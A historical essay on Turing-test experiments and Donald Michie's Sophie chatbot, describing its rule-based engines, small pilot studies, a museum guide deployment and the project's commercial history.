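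Temtsin and colleagues also let their questioners take as long as they liked, and got the opposite result. They ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo, which lasted about 14 minutes on average, and another 37 in which a man pretended to be a woman. Questioners mistook the man for the woman in 21 games and the machine for the human in one. On Copeland's preferred reading of Turing's rules, the machine needed about 21. Longer conversations in these games did not produce more accurate verdicts, so time can't be the whole explanation for the machine's failure. The model's age and its instructions may also have mattered. The researchers told GPT-4-Turbo to reply formally and in no more than two sentences, and the Finnish judges had looked for informality as a sign of a human.

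Other researchers have widened the range of tasks rather than lengthening the conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks. These included conversation, picture captioning and word association, the last of which is close to the unconscious associations that French wanted to probe. The researchers ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges.

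None of these experiments bears on Michie's argument about education. No questioner tried to teach the machine something and then checked what it had learned, and nobody measured whether small talk made people more willing to go on teaching. Nobody tested how well a machine that passed could work with the person it had fooled.

None of them was a full trial of the strong form either, although the 15-minute and Finnish games went some way towards it. Turing wanted jurors who were not experts on machines, but he set no pass mark, so later experimenters have to invent one. The most definite attempt is a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, in which Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass by 2029. The rules, in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test*, call for three judges, three human players whom the judges don't know, and one computer. Each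 judge interviews each of the four players for two hours, so a single trial has 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials.

Barnett (2020) asked on Metaculus, a forecasting website, whether an AI would pass the Turing test before 2030. The forecasters' estimate has stood at 85 per cent, and the question was still open in October 2025. Two hours with a determined judge would be a very different test from anything that Michie's program Sophie faced. Michie later wrote that it could keep a conversation going for about ten minutes if its partner was not too tricky or adversarial.

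## Sophie: how the program conversed and what its trials found

Michie built Sophie to test his suspicion that people mostly don't think while they chat. He thought that something in the other person's remark brings to mind a line that fits the context, and they say it. He compared this with lightning chess, in which a grandmaster has about five seconds for each move. He reckoned that people have about as long to form and deliver a reply. A grandmaster can't calculate much in that time, so she relies on a large memory of patterns and the moves that suit them.

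He came to this view while trying to write conversational programs. In Wheeler and Michie's 2001 interview, he recalled McCarthy's maxim that before trying to make a machine learn a skill, you should see whether you can instruct it in that skill. People who try may discover that the skill is quite unlike what they imagined, and Michie said this was happening to him with conversation. Methods based on logic and linguistics didn't seem to help with realistic chat, which he thought was biologically closer to primates grooming each other than to a Platonic dialogue.

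Michie had a hunch that serious discussion, like small talk about the weather, involves little reasoning on the spot, because reasoning is too slow for the pace of conversation. Someone who defends vegetarianism at dinner has probably read about it, thought about it and met the usual objections many times, so she can draw on what Michie called the "canned fruits of prior reasoning".

Research on chess partly supports the comparison. The psychologist Bruce Burns found in 2004 that results in blitz chess, where each player has about five minutes for the whole game, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' overall skill. Much of strong players' skill must therefore work quickly. But Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters made more serious mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones, so thinking at the board helps too.

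Conversation is even faster than Michie supposed. When Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared ten languages in 2009, they found that people typically begin to answer a question about a fifth of a second after it ends. Preparing even a single word takes more than half a second, so people must start planning their replies while the other person is still talking. They therefore have longer than the gap between turns, and can gain more time by saying "let me think".

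Michie's first step was to find out whether matching patterns in context is enough to sustain human-level conversation for short periods. Success would have confirmed only part of his idea, because it would have shown that a machine can converse in this way, but not that people do. Language models now converse far better than Sophie did, and they generate each reply piece by piece instead of choosing it from a store of lines.

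### What a conversational agent needs

In "Return of the Imitation Game", Michie drew up a "minimal list" of what such a program must simulate. Its replies would be stock lines and rebuttals, put together like Lego bricks as the conversation went along. Besides these, it needed:

- A consistent personal profile.
- Memory, both of the present conversation and of the gist of earlier ones with the same person.
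- A main goal at each stage, such as giving facts, getting them, selling something, wooing or "conning".
- Readiness to leave the goal for small talk whenever rapport needs repair.

Michie thought that ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, had the wheels of conversation but no engine or steering. It could keep a conversation going as long as the user led, but if the user ran out of things to say, it had no purpose of its own and no way to lead the conversation. This matters little when imitating a psychotherapist, ELIZA's best-known role, but a museum guide has to move the visitor from one subject to the next.

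The comparison slightly understates what ELIZA could do. It could save some of the user's remarks and bring one up later when the latest input contained no keywords, but it had no plan for what to do with the answer.

### How the rules worked

Sophie's side of every conversation comes from a script of rules that somebody wrote in advance. Each rule pairs a pattern with one or more responses. The pattern contains ordinary words and wildcards, usually asterisks, that stand for any words. For example, the pattern "* my name is *" matches both "My name is Anna" and "Hello there, my name is Anna". The program can store whatever the last asterisk matched as a variable and include it in a later response, so Anna might see her name again ten minutes later.

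A rule can also have conditions. One rule might have the program ask for the visitor's name only if the name variable is still empty, and another might have it mention her earlier visit only if it has a record of one. Variables and conditions together give the conversation a kind of memory. Without them, the same words would always produce the same set of possible replies.

None of this requires the program to analyse a sentence's grammar, so it can easily make mistakes. If a scripter writes the pattern "* like computers *" with a cheerful response, a visitor who types "I don't like computers much" will get the cheerful response. The scripter can add a rule for "don't like", but then has to think of "can't say I like" and "nobody in my family likes". The first of the two referees of Michie's draft remarked that even some developers of commercial question-answering systems without grammatical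 analysis admitted they would eventually need it.

The second referee asked how the program moved between goal mode, in which it pursued a task, and chat mode, in which it made small talk. The referee wrote that nobody wants a partner to start chatting at the "take it or leave it" point in a negotiation, unless the partner is deliberately stalling. The referee also called getting back from chat to business an art, and asked how Michie conveyed it to the computer.

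Sophie did this with triggers in the script. Suppose the guide is describing an early computer and the visitor types "this is boring". A rule that matches "boring" can trigger chat mode and store the place where the description stopped. The guide then asks what the visitor does at weekends. After a couple of exchanges, another rule triggers a return to the description. The scripter has to foresee the boredom, choose which words signal it and decide how much chat is enough. The scripter therefore supplied the art that the referee had in mind, and the program followed instructions.

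### Two engines: Infobot and ProBot

A separate program, called an engine, compares each input with the script's rules and picks a response. Sophie and the guide at Sydney's Powerhouse Museum ran on an engine called Infobot, which was sold as Infochat. Sammut wrote another engine, ProBot, inside an interpreter for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Both engines group rules into contexts, each covering one topic or stage of a conversation, but they choose between competing rules differently.

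Infobot ranked its rules by giving each an activation level between 0 and 1. If the input matched two rules, one at 0.8 and the other at 0.5, the rule at 0.8 supplied the response. In 2004 Yuhua Li and colleagues at Manchester Metropolitan University published a small example of an Infochat rule. The rule had an activation level of 0.5 and offered help if the user's input contained "help", or if it began with "I do not" and later contained "understand".

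The numbers are flexible but awkward to manage in a large script, because a scripter who adds a rule at 0.7 needs to know which other rules could match the same words and how high they rank. Li and colleagues wanted to replace the patterns with whole example sentences written by scripters. The program would measure how close the user's sentence was in meaning to each example.

ProBot instead tries its rules in a fixed order. It starts with filter rules, which suit remarks that need the same treatment whatever the topic, such as insults. If none matches, it tries the rules of the current context, and if those also fail, it uses the backup rules.

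Sammut illustrated this with a museum visitor who is discussing Turing and says, "Let's talk about robots, instead". Filter rules aren't meant for this kind of sentence, so ProBot tries the rules for the current context, which cover matters such as Turing's life and work. None of them matches, so ProBot turns to the backup rules, one of which recognises the new topic and makes robots the current context. If the visitor next asks "Who invented them?", ProBot looks for an answer first among the rules about robots.

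This lets visitors change the subject without the scripter having to put a rule about robots into every other topic. It also stops a stray word from changing the subject too easily, since ProBot always tries the current context before the backup rules. But if the scripter has ended the Turing context with a rule that matches anything, perhaps so that the guide always has a reply, ProBot will never reach the backup rules and the visitor won't get to robots.

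### Seven students

Jean Hayes-Michie, a psychologist and Michie's wife, ran a small pilot study in 2001. Seven psychology students each had two seven-minute sessions with the program and scored it from 0 to 4 on various traits. It averaged 3.4 for "intelligent" and 3.3 for "friendly", but only 1.9 for "human" and 1.1 for "amusing".

The last score must have been a disappointment. According to a British Library blog post that Scroll.in reprinted, Michie had given Sophie a humorous backstory that included relatives, and an accent described as "Southern California Trash", even though the program used only text.

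With so few students, the averages are unreliable. One student changing a score from 0 to 4 would have moved an average by almost 0.6. The test was also hardly independent, because the study's organiser was married to the program's designer and had helped to found the charity that hoped to earn money from Sophie.

If the scores mean anything, they are the reverse of what Michie might have hoped for. He distinguished between human type and human level, and these students rated Sophie highly for intelligence, which is closer to level, but just below the middle of the scale for being human. They may have been judging it against the software they knew in 2001, in which case 3.4 is a good score for a program and doesn't compare Sophie with a person.

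### The guide at the Powerhouse Museum

Museum visitors were a harder audience than students who had agreed to take part. The guide opened with the question "Ready?", and most visitors quit at that point. Many of those who replied were children, who tried to trip up the guide, and many of the male users were abusive.

Most visitors left at the first word. Those who stayed were probably more curious or more mischievous than average, which limits what their conversations can show. Small talk, such as a question about football, could not win back someone who had already walked off. Improving the program's opening might have made more difference than improving its engine.

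In 2008 Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam described similar abuse of Jabberwacky, an online chatbot whose users often insulted it or turned the conversation to sex. In practice, a public program therefore needs rules that recognise insults, although these rules don't make it more intelligent.

Michie and Sammut drew a more positive lesson, that small talk is critical to holding a user's interest. Their evidence was one research assistant's impressions before and after. Their accounts also differ on whether the version under test could chat at all, so it is hard to say what the assistant was comparing.

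The museum could have gathered much more convincing evidence with a simple experiment, by giving every second visitor a version without small talk and recording how long each person stayed. The claim may still be true, since a guide that can respond to "I'm bored" has an obvious advantage over one that can only repeat its question. But that advantage may be small, or matter only to the few visitors who get that far.

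### What the referees wanted to know

In October 2001 the referees were already asking for stronger evidence. The second referee found Michie's draft fascinating but thought it had too few solid results for a journal paper, and wanted it refereed again. The referee asked for statistics from experiments and a comparison with Turing's criterion, or an explanation if that was the wrong question to ask about Sophie.

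The students' ratings could not answer this, because rating how human a program seems is a different task from telling it apart from a person. Judging by what he told Wheeler at about the same time, Michie would have said that Sophie didn't yet qualify. He called such programs' current performance "superficial and incoherent" and thought that even the 1950 standard, which he considered undemanding, would be met only in the future.

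Michie did a short calculation to show how undemanding Turing's figure was. If 40 per cent of questioners recognise the machine and the other 60 per cent guess at random, half of the guessers will be right. That adds 30 per cent, so 70 per cent of questioners make the correct identification. A machine can therefore meet Turing's figure even when 40 per cent of questioners have recognised it. Michie believed that the chatbots of 2001 might reach this level with some tuning.

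The first referee recommended publication but feared that readers would think Sophie little more sophisticated than ELIZA. The referee asked for more detail and for a clearer distinction between the parts of such programs that bluffed and the parts that really supplied information. The confusion was understandable, since the British Library's *Administrative papers* lists correspondence among the 1999 papers of Michie's charity that introduces Sophie as "an ELIZA chat facility" that could bring in money.

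This understates Sophie's design. Sophie had contexts to move between, a profile of the user and a goal to return to after a digression, all of which ELIZA lacked. Having the same users try both programs would have been the natural way to find out whether these additions made Sophie a noticeably better conversational partner, and ELIZA was freely available.

Michie and the first referee also disagreed about rapport. The referee liked the emphasis on it but distinguished "real rapport" from an illusory or surface kind. The referee thought the strong form of Turing's test might require real rapport, and that systems like Sophie could probably achieve only the other kind. Michie replied that rapport is something the user feels, so only the user can judge whether it is there.

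That position makes sense for a museum exhibit, where the guide has done its job if visitors feel in touch with it and stay. It is less helpful for defending Sophie against the comparison with ELIZA, because ELIZA had also produced what Michie defined as rapport. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

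The definition also fits badly with Michie's reason for caring about rapport, which was that people would need it to teach a machine. A teacher may feel that a pupil is following every word when the pupil has learned nothing. Such rapport would keep the teacher willing to continue, but the machine would also have to understand the lesson. The referee's distinction is useful here, since "real" rapport would presumably include some understanding by the machine.

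### Selling the engine, and Sophie after 2001

Michie hoped that conversational agents would earn enough to cover their costs. In 1994 he founded the charity behind Sophie, the Human-Computer Learning Foundation, with Jean Hayes-Michie and the television producer Rupert Macnee, according to the British Library's description of *The Human-Computer Learning Foundation archive*. Its idea was that people and computers could learn from each other as they worked, exchanging half-formed concepts that neither could develop alone. In 1999 the founders were considering a deal with Virtual Personalities, an American company that sold a talking character named Sylvie. By 2000 they were discussing Sophie's cost and launch date, according to the British Library's *Administrative papers* for that year.

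Michie listed many possible uses for conversational agents in his interview with Wheeler. Besides guiding people round museums and online shops, they could help immigrants practise English, keep isolated old people company and train the unemployed. An electronic book could have footnotes that answered the reader's questions. He also saw a chance to fill the scripts with "unobtrusive factology" about matters that worried him, such as the world's shrinking water supplies. Lanier, who worried about people deferring to software, would have disliked this plan even if the facts were good.

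Convagent, a company based at Manchester Metropolitan University, handled the engine. The computer scientist Zuhair Bandar's group at the university had helped with Sophie. Convagent published the manual that Michie and Sammut wrote in 2001 for people scripting Infochat. Companies House's *Company Overview for CONVAGENT LIMITED (03025094)* shows that the company had existed since 1995 as Inhoco 398 Limited and took its new name at the end of January 2001. The British Library's *Copies of agreements relating to the Human Computer Learning Foundation* lists contracts from 2001 and 2002 between the charity and Convagent on consultancy and intellectual property.

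The Manchester group later focused more on tasks than on small talk. *Goal Orientated Conversational Agents* (Crockett, Bandar and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that converse to achieve something specific, such as giving people consistent advice on their own situation at any hour. The group had formed a company, very probably Convagent, and found the business side difficult. They wrote that academics know little about business and can spend a great deal of time building one-off prototypes for firms that might buy. Convagent closed in July 2018, by which time Companies House classed it as non-trading.

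Michie meanwhile kept working on Sophie with Wheeler and another colleague, David Mason. In about 2005 Michie described a version whose words appeared under a colour photograph of its supposed face. It learned facts about each user during a chat and kept them for the next one. The scripting language was now called Patternscript and the engine Interlex.

Michie's estimate of ten minutes' conversation with a co-operative partner applied to this version. That is twice Turing's five minutes, but Turing's questioner is adversarial by definition, and the children at the museum were adversarial too. Michie gave no figures to support the estimate. He and his colleagues hoped to put Sophie in front of the public early in 2006, a little over a year before his death.

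Michie acknowledged that longer conversations would require Sophie to have a great deal of everyday knowledge, and that somebody had to write all of it into scripts. He had met much the same difficulty with the expert systems of the 1980s. His next task was to develop "intelligent editors" that would gradually automate the scripting.
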